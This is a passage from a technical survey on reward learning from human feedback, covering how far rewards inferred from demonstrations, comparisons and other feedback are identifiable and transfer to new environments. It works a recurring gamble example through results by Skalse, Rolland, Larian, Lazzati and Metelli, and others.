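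A cautious user may care about the spread of possible returns as well as the average. The Q-values in the gamble example are the same whether the two outcomes are worth 1 and 0 or both worth 0.5. If the user wants to avoid any return below 0.3, the gamble is unacceptable in the first case and safe in the second. Returns or Boltzmann comparisons of full trajectories distinguish the two cases, so adding either one to the Q-values can change the decision even though the environment stays the same.

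The aim may also be to understand the person. Skalse distinguishes this from imitation, where the inferred preferences needn't be the demonstrator's real ones as long as they help the learner copy the behaviour. An assistant that has only seen someone gamble may be able to gamble correctly on their behalf, but it doesn't know whether to congratulate them on the result. Noiseless comparisons would give it enough information to know. Without that information, it can also make a wrong decision if the probability of the good outcome changes.

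## What changes when the learned reward is used in a different environment?

Engineers often collect feedback in one environment and use the learned reward in another. For example, they may train a robot in a simulator whose physics only approximates the real world. The best policy can differ between the two environments even though the person's reward stays the same, so rewards that lead to the same best policy in training may lead to different ones in the new environment.

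Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the gamble example. For any p, the gamble's advantage over the safe option is

[(g + b)/2 − c] + (p − 0.5)(g − b).

From demonstrations at p = 0.5, a learner can infer that the bracketed term is 0.1, but it can't infer anything about g − b. A reward that swaps the values of the good and bad outcomes therefore fits every demonstration, even though it changes g − b from 1 to −1. If the learner has settled on this swapped reward, then at p = 0.9 it calculates an advantage of 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 and plays safe. The true advantage is 0.5, so its regret is 0.5. At p = 0.5, its regret could have been at most 0.1.

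### Any change in the probabilities can matter

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 4.2. It applies to any source that leaves S′-redistribution undetermined, and it concerns the actions whose transition probabilities differ between the training environment and the new one. For any numbers assigned to these actions, some reward fits all the training data and gives each action its assigned number as its expected reward in the new environment.

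The proof takes one state and action at a time. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the lists of next-state probabilities in the two environments, and let x be the list of rewards for those next states. The rewards have to satisfy two equations:

τ₁·x = the expected reward in the training environment

τ₂·x = the chosen number.

Each list of probabilities sums to 1, so two different lists cannot be multiples of each other, and the equations always have a solution. In the gamble example with c = 0.4, the equations are g + b = 1 and 0.9g + 0.1b = the chosen number. Setting g to −125.125 and b to 126.125 makes the gamble appear to be worth −100 at p = 0.9.

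The theorem covers everything a learner could compute from Q-values, including the policies of optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a very wide range of data sources are too ambiguous to guarantee that a reward transfers to a new environment.

The theorem holds however small the change in probabilities is, but a small change misleads the learner only if the rewards are extreme. At p = 0.51, the learner would wrongly play safe only if g − b were below −10. If it knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then g − b is between −1 and 1, and the gamble is the right choice under every remaining reward for any p between 0.4 and 0.6. A known limit on the size of rewards therefore protects the learner against small errors in its simulator, but not against a move to a very different environment.

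### Rewards that ignore the next state

Theorem 4.2 requires a reward that can vary with the next state, because otherwise there is nothing to redistribute. Appendix E of the paper discusses the narrower assumption that rewards depend only on the state and action.

This assumption would give the whole gamble a reward of 0.5 for every p. The learner would correctly gamble at p = 0.9, but it would also gamble at p = 0.3, where the gamble is worth only 0.3, which is 0.1 less than the alternative. The assumption removes the ambiguity by ruling out the true reward. Skalse and colleagues caution that the assumption may or may not be warranted.

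A designer can add states to satisfy the assumption without misrepresenting the person. In the gamble example with no discounting, each outcome can become a state that the agent passes through, collecting g, b or c as it leaves. The reward then depends only on the state. Q-values include the values of the new states, so they reveal g and b separately. But a demonstrator has no choice in those states, so its behaviour still reveals only the average of g and b, and the swapped reward still fits.

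Skalse and colleagues write that, for rewards of this kind, Boltzmann-rational policies leave the reward exactly as ambiguous as Boltzmann comparisons of trajectories do. The example shows that this isn't true when outcomes are random, because comparisons can distinguish the good outcome from the bad one. The unknown state values add a shaping term to the expected rewards, averaged over the next states. Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any transition probabilities, but averaged shaping is guaranteed to do so only under the probabilities used to compute the average.

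### When comparisons carry over

Theorem 4.2 does not apply to comparisons of full trajectories, because these comparisons reveal how reward is divided between next states. With Boltzmann noise and unlimited data, the learned reward transfers to any new environment whose reachable transitions were all reachable in the old one. This result is derived from Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 3.9 but is not itself a theorem in their paper.

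By Theorem 3.9, any reward R′ that fits the comparisons satisfies

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on every transition that was reachable during training, where R is the true reward. If the new environment contains only such transitions, the equation holds on all of them. Shaping never changes the best action, whatever the transition probabilities are, so these can change freely.

In the gamble example, comparisons at p = 0.5 give g − c = 0.6 and c − b = 0.4. The gamble's advantage is therefore p − 0.4 for every p, so the learner should gamble when p is above 0.4. The same argument works for numerical returns, unrestricted corrections and comparisons of lotteries, since these determine the reward on reachable transitions up to shaping and, for lotteries, positive scaling.

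The condition on reachable transitions is necessary. At p = 0.5 the safe option never leads to the good outcome, so the comparisons would also fit a reward of 1,000 for the transition from the safe option to the good outcome. If the safe option led there 1% of the time in the new environment, a learner with this reward would value the safe option at more than 10.

The discount factor also has to stay the same. In the earlier corridor example, where γ = 0.9, the robot's two rewards could be 0 then 1, or 0.9 then 0. Suppose the robot can take an immediate reward of 0.7 instead, and γ falls to 0.5. If the first pair is true, the corridor returns only 0.5, so the robot should take the 0.7. But a robot using the second pair chooses the corridor, because that pair still gives a return of 0.9.

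### Noiseless comparisons and one demonstration

Rewards learned from noiseless comparisons transfer less well. The comparisons show only that x = (c − b)/(g − b), the position of the safe outcome on the scale from bad to good, is between 0 and 1. The gamble is better when p is above x, so the comparisons alone do not determine the better choice at p = 0.9, where the safe option would be better if x were 0.95.

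One maximally supportive optimal demonstration at p = 0.5 doesn't determine the right choice at p = 0.9 either, because the swapped reward also fits that demonstration. Together, the two sources show that x is between 0 and 0.5, so the gamble is the right choice at any p of at least 0.5, including 0.9.

The comparisons do not change the choice at p = 0.5, but they prevent a regret of 0.5 at p = 0.9. A second feedback type can therefore be worth collecting even if it does not affect any decision in the environment where people provide it.

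The two kinds of feedback do not determine what the learner should do at p = 0.3. It should gamble if x is 0.2 but play safe if x is 0.4. More data of the same kinds at p = 0.5 would not help, so the learner has to choose by weighing how bad each mistake could be.

### Demonstrations from several environments

A demonstration at a different p would help narrow down x. An optimal demonstrator plays safe at p = 0.3, which shows that x is at least 0.3. If the learner can choose p, it can keep halving the range that contains x, as it could with questions about lotteries, except that the person answers by acting.

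In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh study an agent that acts for the same person in a sequence of tasks and presents a policy for each one. If the policy is worse than what the person would have done, the person is surprised and demonstrates the optimal policy. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low.

When the agent can choose the tasks, Amin, Jiang and Singh give an efficient algorithm for identifying the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) describes this result as recovering the reward to within a constant shift. When the agent has no control over the tasks, Amin, Jiang and Singh instead bound the total number of surprises. An agent can stop surprising people without knowing their reward. For example, if every task is the gamble at p = 0.5, one demonstration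 prevents all further surprises, but the agent never learns which outcome is good.

They also consider an agent that can choose the reward of each task but not the environment. In the gamble example, a similar experiment would offer the person a known bonus for playing safe. The person switches to playing safe when the bonus exceeds 0.1, which reveals the size of the gamble's advantage even though the person never makes mistakes. But with p fixed at 0.5, no bonus can separate g from b, because the person's choices still depend only on the average of the two.

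A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator's policy in one environment is compatible with any value function V, so it does not determine the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that policies for the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant. Their test for "sufficiently different" involves every possible pair of value functions, which makes it hard to check. Rolland and colleagues replace it with an equivalent condition that a computer can check.

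### The rank condition

Suppose two demonstrators have the same reward R(s, a) and the same β but act in different environments. The inversion formula gives the reward in terms of either demonstrator's policy:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)]

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

The subscripts mark the two environments. Since both expressions equal the same reward, they equal each other, and rearranging gives

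V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] − V₂(s) + γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)] = (1/β) log [π₂(a | s)/π₁(a | s)].

The learner can observe everything on the right. With n states and k actions, there are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of V₁ and V₂ in each state. If the equations determine V₁, they also determine the reward.

The equations can never determine the reward completely. Adding a constant κ to every reward raises V₁ by κ/(1 − γ₁) and V₂ by κ/(1 − γ₂), and these changes cancel on the left-hand side, so at most 2n − 1 of the equations can be independent. Rolland and colleagues prove that the demonstrators identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients reaches this maximum rank of 2n − 1. The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so a designer can check whether two environments are different enough before collecting any demonstrations. For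 three demonstrators, the required rank is 3n − 1.

As in the earlier examples with segments of equal length, the leftover constant matters only in tasks that can end. A learner that knows terminal states give no reward can determine the constant.

The condition becomes simpler if the demonstrators share an environment and differ only in their discount factors. Let W = γ₁V₁ − γ₂V₂. The equation above then becomes

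V₁(s) − V₂(s) − E[W(s′)] = (1/β) log [π₂(a | s)/π₁(a | s)].

Subtracting the equations for two actions in the same state removes V₁(s) − V₂(s) and leaves the difference in the expected value of W after the two actions. If the actions differ enough in where they lead, these differences determine W up to a constant. The equation then gives V₁ − V₂, which together with W gives V₁. However, a more patient demonstrator would not help in the gamble example, because patience does not change the odds of the good outcome.

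Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward, even up to a constant, if the state includes what they call an exogenous variable. These are variables the agent's actions don't affect, such as weather or customer demand. Watching shopkeepers in many towns cannot reveal whether they enjoy rain, because a bonus for rain adds the same amount to every policy's return. For the same reason, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent cannot influence the weather. It would matter to someone using the learned reward to decide which town to open a shop in.

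### Transfer without identifying the reward

To derive the rank condition, we had to assume that an action has the same expected reward in both environments. That assumption fails if the reward depends on the next state. For example, the gamble's expected reward is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.9 at p = 0.9, so we cannot simply equate the two inversions.

The version of the example with extra outcome states avoids this problem, but it fails the rank condition because the demonstrator has a real choice only at the start. The learner can still work out the best choice for every p, though not the overall level of the rewards. With β = 1, the demonstrator gambles 52.5% of the time at p = 0.5 and 62.2% of the time at p = 0.9, so the gamble's advantages are 0.1 and 0.5. The advantage is linear in p, so these two values determine it everywhere. It crosses zero at p = 0.4, so gambling is better only when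 p is above 0.4.

Rolland and colleagues give a general condition under which any reward that fits two demonstrators yields an optimal policy in a third environment. For a learner that only needs to act well, meeting this condition is a more suitable goal than identifying the reward, because ambiguity that would not affect the new policy does not need to be resolved.

With limited data, the two environments also need to differ enough. If the learner sees 1,600 choices at each p, the standard error of each advantage is about 0.05. The standard error of g − b is then about 0.18 when the second p is 0.9, but about 7 when it is 0.51. Rolland and colleagues also point out that a tiny error in estimated transition probabilities can change the rank of a matrix, so the test may wrongly indicate that two environments differ enough. They provide a separate condition for estimated probabilities.

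### What a single environment never shows

Some ambiguity remains after people have given every type of feedback in an environment. For example, if a robot trains in a building without stairs, no demonstration, comparison, correction or stop there shows how much the robot's owner minds it using stairs.

Larian and colleagues make this precise in their Theorem 1. As before, the reward is a weighted sum of features, R = w·x, and feedback depends on differences between the feature totals of trajectories. Let V₁ be the span of these differences in the first environment, and V₂ their span in the second. If V₂ contains a direction not in V₁, some wrong weights fit all possible feedback from the first environment but not all feedback from the second.

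We can find such weights using u, the part of the missing direction that is perpendicular to V₁. Adding any multiple of u to the true weights leaves every comparison in the first environment unchanged, because u·d = 0 for every feature difference d in V₁. Some feature difference in the second environment has a nonzero component along u, so adding a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses a preference there. In the building example, adding a multiple of u would change only the weight on stairs.

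The theorem does not show that the wrong weights lead to a worse policy, because the reversed preference might be between two trajectories that no reasonable policy would produce.

Larian and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two small grids of white and grey cells. All rewards that fit the optimal demonstrations in the first grid also fit those in the second, but some rewards that fit the second do not fit the first, so a teacher who has to pick one grid should pick the first. However, the theorem's condition does not hold for this pair, because the demonstrations in each grid impose two constraints in different directions, which already span the whole space of two weights. The grids involve the same features but differ in how tightly they constrain the weights.

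This kind of difference seems to be common. Larian and colleagues sampled 200 layouts of a 2 × 3 grid, 40 for each number of grey cells from one to five, and computed which rewards fit all the optimal demonstrations in each layout. Some layouts left only a thin wedge of possible weights, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger region.

### Choosing environments to teach in

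Larian and colleagues use these differences in a teaching method called Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT). The teacher knows the true reward and lists every constraint that feedback could produce in the training environments. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most constraints not yet covered, until the chosen environments cover the whole list. Then it picks individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way.

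The tests of HSCOT used 6 × 6 grid worlds and LavaMiniGrid, in which an agent has to reach a goal without entering lava. Each domain had 50 generated environments with the same true reward but different layouts, including 10 held out for testing. The whole procedure was repeated with 10 random seeds. The baseline, uniform teaching, drew the same number of pieces of feedback at random from across the training environments.

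With each feedback type used alone, HSCOT had zero regret on the held-out grid worlds and near-zero regret on the held-out lava environments. Uniform teaching had higher regret in every case. When Larian and colleagues combined demonstrations with stops, corrections or comparisons, HSCOT had near-zero regret in both domains.

This is good evidence that well-chosen feedback from several environments can produce a reward that transfers to similar ones. Single feedback types had already brought the regret to about zero, so the result doesn't show that mixing types helps. The type did make some difference. In a set of maps covering all 50 lava environments, the mean regret was 0.188 with stops and zero with each of the other three types.

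The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing environments, because HSCOT chooses both the environments and the feedback within them, while the baseline chooses neither. The baseline used slightly more environments on average. With demonstrations, for example, it used 5.2 grid worlds and HSCOT used 4.3. The benefit therefore came from which environments and pieces of feedback the teacher picked, not from how many environments it used.

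Two features of the setup limit how far its results apply to other learners. HSCOT needs a teacher who already knows the true reward, so a learner could not use it to choose which environments to ask about. The environments are also deterministic and their rewards do not depend on the next state, which rules out the ambiguity in Theorem 4.2.

### Another environment or another feedback type

Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce ambiguity where combining feedback types in one environment does not. In the gamble example, whether it does depends on the environment and the feedback type. The table's results are for unlimited data, known β where there is Boltzmann noise, and maximally supportive optimal demonstrators. The last column lists the values of p, strictly between 0 and 1, for which the same option is best under every remaining reward.

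| Feedback | What it reveals | Where the choice is settled |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstration at p = 0.5 | (g + b)/2 > c | Only p = 0.5 |
| Noiseless comparisons | x is between 0 and 1 | Nowhere |
| Both of these | x is between 0 and 0.5 | p of 0.5 or more |
| Optimal demonstrations at p = 0.5 and 0.9 | The gamble is better at both | p from 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Optimal demonstrations at p = 0.3 and 0.5 | x is between 0.3 and 0.5 | p up to 0.3, and 0.5 or more |
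| Boltzmann demonstrations at p = 0.5 and 0.9 | x = 0.4 | Everywhere |
| Boltzmann comparisons | x = 0.4 | Everywhere |

If the learner already has an optimal demonstration at p = 0.5, a demonstration at p = 0.3 is more useful than noiseless comparisons. The demonstrator plays safe at 0.3 and gambles at 0.5, so

0.3g + 0.7b < c < 0.5g + 0.5b.

This is possible only if g is greater than b, and it also places c between them. The two demonstrations therefore reveal everything that the comparisons would, and they narrow the range of x further. A demonstration at p = 0.9 is less useful because the person gambles again, and that doesn't show which outcome is better. A learner that does not know x cannot tell in advance which values of p will make the person switch.

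Comparisons have a larger advantage when actions have many possible outcomes. Suppose an action can lead to ten next states. Q-values from one environment give one equation for the ten rewards, so the learner needs ten environments whose transition probabilities are linearly independent. Boltzmann comparisons of full trajectories can reveal the differences between all ten rewards in a single environment if the trajectories are otherwise the same.

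Comparisons may also be easier to collect, because people can compare recordings of outcomes without anyone changing the odds of those outcomes. But if all the recordings come from a building without stairs, the robot still won't learn whether its owner minds it using stairs.

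## How much can the remaining ambiguity cost?

Under Skalse and colleagues' test, a task tolerates ambiguity only if every remaining reward gives the same result. One reward with a different result is enough to fail the test, even if the learner would lose almost nothing by acting on the wrong reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure how much the learner could lose.

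### Constraints and losses

In their framework, each piece of feedback, whatever its type, is a constraint on the true reward, and the feasible set is the intersection of these constraints.

A task consists of a set of possible outputs and a loss L(R, x), which measures how bad output x is if R is the true reward. When the task is to choose a policy, x is a policy and the loss is its regret under R. When the task is to estimate how much better one policy is than another, x is a number and the loss is the error in the estimate.

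The learner doesn't know the true reward, but it can work out the largest loss that each output could have under any reward in the feasible set. The robust choice is the output whose largest loss is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli call this loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task:

uninformativeness = minₓ max_R L(R, x), with R ranging over the feasible set.

If the constraints are true, the robust choice never loses more than the uninformativeness. Extra feedback can't increase the uninformativeness, because it only removes rewards from the feasible set, and that can't increase any output's largest loss.

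For example, suppose the feedback leaves two possible rewards for three actions, (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 1, 0). The two rewards have different best actions, so the ambiguity fails the yes-or-no test. But a learner that always takes the first action loses nothing under the first reward and only 0.1 under the second. The best mix takes the first action about 91% of the time and the second otherwise, and it loses at most about 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli are mistaken in suggesting that mixing the first two actions equally is better than always taking the first, since the equal mix loses 0.5 under the first reward.

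### Picking any reward that fits

Most reward learning algorithms pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli object that this gives no reason to expect a small loss and no estimate of how large the loss could be.

How much the robust choice improves on this depends on the loss. Suppose the task is to output a reward, and the loss is an ordinary distance between rewards. Let D be the distance between the two feasible rewards furthest apart. An arbitrary feasible reward is at most D from the truth. Any output is at least D/2 from one of those two rewards, because its distances to them add up to at least D. The robust choice can therefore halve the worst-case loss at best.

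The improvement can be much larger for regret, which is not a distance. For example, if a demonstrator always gambles at p = 0.5 but might not show every optimal action, a learner that chooses the zero reward may play safe. The robust learner gambles, which is optimal under every reward in the feasible set, so the uninformativeness is zero.

The robust output may not match any feasible reward. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a driver who is late and drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. Either the driver always drives fast or they break the limit only when late. For a day when the driver is not late, the first explanation predicts a speed of 100 km/h and the second predicts 50. A prediction of 75 is off by 25 in either case, while each of the other predictions could be off by 50. The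 best output also depends on the task. 75 is the safest estimate of the speed, but it doesn't help predict whether the driver will obey the limit.

### Estimating the difference between two policies

Finding the robust policy is computationally hard in general. Lazzati and Metelli propose Rob-ReL, an algorithm for the easier task of estimating how much higher a person's expected return is under one policy than under another. It accepts near-optimal demonstrations, noiseless comparisons of trajectories, and noiseless comparisons of policies, where the person watches two other agents and says which behaves better. The feedback can come from several environments with the same states and actions.

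The algorithm works as follows:

1. From recorded trajectories, estimate how often each policy takes each action in each state. For demonstrations, also explore the environment to estimate its transition probabilities, because the constraint compares the demonstrator with the best possible policy.
2. Find the smallest difference in expected return, m, over all rewards in the feasible set.
3. Find the largest difference, M.
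4. Output the midpoint, (m + M)/2, and report half the width, (M − m)/2, as the worst-case error.

The midpoint is the robust choice because it minimizes the largest possible error. An estimate x can be too high by up to x − m or too low by up to M − x, and the larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at x = (m + M)/2.

The second and third steps are manageable because expected return is linear in the reward. Each comparison is therefore a linear constraint, and each demonstration is a convex constraint because the best possible return is a maximum of linear functions. A search over the rewards that satisfy these constraints can't get stuck at a value that is only locally best. Rob-ReL alternates between adjusting the reward and adjusting a penalty on each constraint, and the penalty grows while the reward violates that constraint.

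Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a chosen ε. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε². The proof assumes that some reward satisfies every constraint with some margin. It therefore doesn't cover demonstrators who are assumed to be perfectly optimal, because no reward can make a policy better than optimal.

### Six pieces of feedback

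Lazzati and Metelli illustrate Rob-ReL with a three-lane road on which an agent can pass balls, squares and triangles. Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner must estimate how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left, over five steps. The true difference is 0.39. The learner receives one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons.

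Over the feasible set, the difference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL therefore output the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. The true difference was 0.39, so its actual error was 0.19. Choosing an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of up to 1.01 with that true value, or about 1.64 if the truth had been at one end of the range and the chosen reward's value at the other.

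The range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback of three types were not enough to determine even which policy Alice prefers. A learner that had to pick one should still steer right, because that loses at most 0.62, while steering left could lose 1.02.

The width of this range is weak evidence about how much ambiguity mixed feedback usually leaves. It depends partly on the numerical margins that Lazzati and Metelli attached to most of the constraints. For instance, they allowed the demonstrator to fall short of the best policy by up to 1, more than twice the difference the learner was trying to estimate. They also report only the combined range, so the experiment doesn't show what each feedback type contributed. They gave Rob-ReL the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the result includes no error from limited data.

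### A better guarantee and a worse choice

In the gamble example, noiseless comparisons and an optimal demonstration at p = 0.5 leave the choice at p = 0.3 open, but the robust approach still gives an answer. Suppose the learner knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without some such limit, the possible rewards could be doubled repeatedly, and the worst-case regret would have no upper bound. The largest regrets occur when g = 1 and b = 0, so the gamble is worth 0.3 and the safe option is worth x.

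With comparisons alone, x can be anything between 0 and 1. Regret could be as high as 0.7 for gambling and 0.3 for playing safe, so a learner that has to pick one option without randomizing minimizes its worst-case regret by playing safe.

The demonstration narrows x to between 0 and 0.5. The safe option could still have a regret of up to 0.3, but the gamble's regret is now at most 0.2. The learner therefore switches to the gamble, which lowers its worst-case regret from 0.3 to 0.2. However, the true x is 0.4, so the safe option is better and the learner's actual regret rises from 0 to 0.1.

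The demonstration correctly ruled out the values of x above 0.5, which made gambling look most dangerous. If x had been 0.1, the same switch would have reduced the regret from 0.2 to 0. The guarantee depends on the worst reward in the feasible set, so improving it doesn't always improve the result under the true reward.

Estimates can get worse in the same way. If g = 1 and b = 0, the gamble's advantage at p = 0.3 is 0.3 − x. The midpoint estimate of this advantage is −0.2 from the comparisons alone and 0.05 from both sources. Using both sources lowers the worst-case error from 0.5 to 0.25, but the true advantage is −0.1, so the actual error rises from 0.1 to 0.15.

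Randomizing lowers the worst-case regret in both cases. With comparisons alone, the best mix is to gamble 30% of the time, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.21. With both sources, the best mix is to gamble 60% of the time, which lowers the worst case to 0.12 but still doubles the actual expected regret, from 0.03 to 0.06.

### Averaging over the remaining rewards

A learner can also weigh the remaining rewards by how likely they are. Jeon and colleagues combine feedback types this way, updating a probability distribution over rewards after each piece of feedback. The learner can then choose the policy with the lowest average regret.

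*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that this policy is the best one for the average reward. The best possible return under each reward doesn't depend on which policy the learner chooses, so the learner only has to maximize its policy's average return. Return is linear in the reward, so this average equals the policy's return under the average reward. The learner can therefore use an ordinary planning algorithm.

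In the gamble example with g = 1 and b = 0, suppose every remaining value of x is equally likely. With comparisons alone, the average x is 0.5, so the learner plays safe at p = 0.3. Adding the demonstration lowers the average to 0.25, so the learner gambles. Averaging leads to the same wrong switch as the robust approach. A learner with good reason to think x is probably close to 0.4 would still play safe, but that information would come from outside the feedback.

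Treating all rewards as equally likely can also favour some options over others. Suppose the gamble example has a third option, and all four outcome rewards are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At p = 0.5, the gamble is the best option only 29% of the time, while each of the other two is best 35% of the time. The gamble's value is an average of two rewards, so it is less often extreme. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the usual uniform distribution can favour some policies in this way, even before the learner sees any demonstrations.

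They correct this by limiting the sizes of the value function and the shortfalls, instead of the size of the reward. With suitable limits, every policy that the expert might demonstrate corresponds to an equal volume of rewards. The average reward in the feasible set, or centroid, then has a simple formula for each model of the demonstrator. Up to rescaling, it is:

| Demonstrator | Centroid | Gamble and safe option, β = 1 |
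|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the demonstrated action, 0 for the others | 1 and 0 |
| Maximum-causal-entropy | log π(a \| s) | −0.644 and −0.744 |
| Boltzmann-rational | log of π(a \| s) divided by the probability of the likeliest action | 0 and −0.1 |

The first formula applies to states the demonstrator visits. The second gives the reward the learner would get by setting V to zero in the inversion formula for demonstrations.

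In the original environment, a policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward. In a new environment, the centroid favours repeating the expert's actions. In the gamble example, a learner using it would gamble at every p, even at 0.3, where the safe option is better. Lazzati and Metelli tested the method in grid worlds where the arrow actions worked backwards in the new environment. The resulting policies repeated the expert's actions as far as possible in the states the expert had visited. This makes sense if the expert valued the actions themselves, but not if the expert pressed right to reach the cell on the right, because pressing right now moves the agent left.

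The two papers also differ on which criterion to use. The centroid paper says worst-case methods may be too conservative and prefers averages. The robustness paper uses the worst case because it assumes the learner has no probability distribution over rewards. The choice matters most when a policy would perform very badly under a few unlikely rewards.

### Why volume is a poor guide

Researchers often measure ambiguity by the volume of the feasible set, as Larian and colleagues do. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compares plain choices between two trajectories with slider feedback, which also records how strong the preference is. Slider feedback removes more volume and gives a smaller bound on the worst-case error, because every reward in its feasible set also fits the plain choices.

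When neither set contains the other, the smaller one can give a worse guarantee. The table shows this for the gamble example, where the feedback comes from p = 0.5 and the learner knows that g, b and c are between 0 and 1. Each of the last three columns gives the robust choice and its worst-case regret.

| Feedback | Share of rewards left | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless comparisons | 1/6 | Safe, 0.3 | Either, 0.5 | Gamble, 0.1 |
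| Optimal demonstration | 1/2 | Gamble, 0.2 | Gamble, 0 | Gamble, 0.4 |
| Both | 1/12 | Gamble, 0.2 | Gamble, 0 | Gamble, 0 |

The comparisons leave one of the six possible orders of the three rewards. The demonstration leaves three times as much volume but gives better guarantees at p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, while the comparisons give the better guarantee at p = 0.9. Adding comparisons to the demonstration always removes five-sixths of the remaining volume but improves the guarantee only at p = 0.9.

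A feasible set with zero volume can still allow a serious mistake. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known β reveals that (g + b)/2 − c is exactly 0.1, and the rewards that satisfy this equation form a flat surface with zero volume. At p = 0.9 the robust choice is still to gamble, but it could lose up to 0.3, three times as much as with noiseless comparisons. The possible loss is larger because the surface includes rewards for which the bad outcome is better than the good one, which the comparisons rule out.

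A learner that uses volume to decide what to ask next can also choose badly. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing new feedback by how uninformative the result could be for the task in the worst case. Suppose the learner knows that x is between 0 and 0.5 and has to choose at p = 0.3. It can again ask the person to choose between the safe outcome and a lottery with probability q of the good outcome. Setting q to 0.25 cuts the range of x in half, but the learner could still have a regret of 0.05. Setting q to 0.3 divides the range less evenly, but the learner will know which option to choose after either answer.

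## What do experiments that mix feedback types show?

A mixture of feedback types can do better than a single type because it lowers ambiguity, ruling out rewards that the single type could never rule out. It may also do better only because it speeds up learning, in which case the single type would reach the same result with more data. To tell these apart, an experiment has to measure the single type's error as the amount of feedback grows. The mixture has removed ambiguity if that error levels off above the mixture's, but has only sped up learning if the error keeps falling to the same level.

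Redundant sources can speed up learning simply by adding data. In the earlier calculation for the gamble example, adding 1,700 comparisons to 1,600 demonstrated choices reduced the standard error from 0.05 to about 0.035. Using half of each would give a standard error of about 0.05 again, so the whole gain came from having about twice as much data.

Mixing can also help when the total amount of feedback stays the same, if one source is more informative about part of the reward. Suppose the demonstrator has β = 10, the person making comparisons has β = 1, and the learner needs the gamble's advantage at p = 0.9. This equals the advantage at p = 0.5 plus 0.4(g − b). Estimating it with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 1,740 comparisons alone. The same precision takes about 100 demonstrations at p = 0.5 to estimate the first term and 410 comparisons of the good outcome with the bad one to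 estimate the second. The demonstrations would be redundant if comparisons were unlimited, but here they replace more than 1,300 comparisons. If the demonstrator's β were also 1, this mixture would need about 3,400 items, so comparisons alone would be better.

### One demonstration in place of many comparisons

The clearest evidence of faster learning comes from robotics. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) use demonstrations to form a probability distribution over rewards, then update it with comparisons that the robot chooses. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and measure success by how closely the direction of the learned weights matches that of the true weights.

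With simulated people, one demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar lander task and 20 with a simulated robot arm. The learner that used only comparisons caught up, as one would expect if the demonstration only saved time. In a second experiment, the demonstration helped most when the robot had asked few questions.

Starting with three demonstrations instead of one slowed learning on the robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to produce. Bıyık and colleagues explain that several poor demonstrations make the learner confident in the wrong rewards, which the comparisons then have to correct.

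### Four feedback types in MAVRL

Baur and colleagues combine demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops in a method called MAVRL. For any candidate reward, the method multiplies the probabilities of all the feedback received, using a separate noise model for each type. The noise models determine how much each item counts, so nobody has to choose weights for the types by hand. One neural network estimates the reward of each state or action, along with its uncertainty. A second estimates Q-values, which the models of demonstrations and stops require, and a penalty keeps the two networks consistent with the Bellman equation.

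All the feedback is simulated. Maps of the learned rewards in a 10 × 10 grid with traps show how the types differ:

- Two demonstrations leave little uncertainty along the demonstrated paths and a great deal elsewhere.
- Comparisons, 256 of them, cover more of the grid but can give high rewards to cells that are merely on the way to the goal.
- 128 ratings pick out the goal but reveal little about the cells around it.
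- Stops identify the dangerous regions but not where to go instead.

The reward learned from the combined feedback resembles the true one and identifies both the good and the bad cells. But the combined learner had more data than the others. The blank regions left by two demonstrations are mostly places the demonstrator has not yet visited, so more demonstrations would eventually fill them in.

The main test used three grids, named for their cliff, sparse rewards and traps. When learning from a single feedback type, the learner received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, one demonstration or 256 stops. For the full mixture, it received all 385 items. In a second test, it received 64 items in total, whether from one type or a mixture. The table shows each policy's true return, with the main test's average over 10 runs before the slash and the second test's result after it. A random policy scores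 0, and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Feedback | Cliff | Sparse | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59.2 / 59.0 | 80.0 / 70.0 | 78.3 / 74.5 |
| Demonstrations | 80.4 / 45.4 | 95.0 / 60.7 | 46.5 / 45.0 |
| Ratings | 41.1 / 61.6 | 58.8 / 64.7 | 60.4 / 59.2 |
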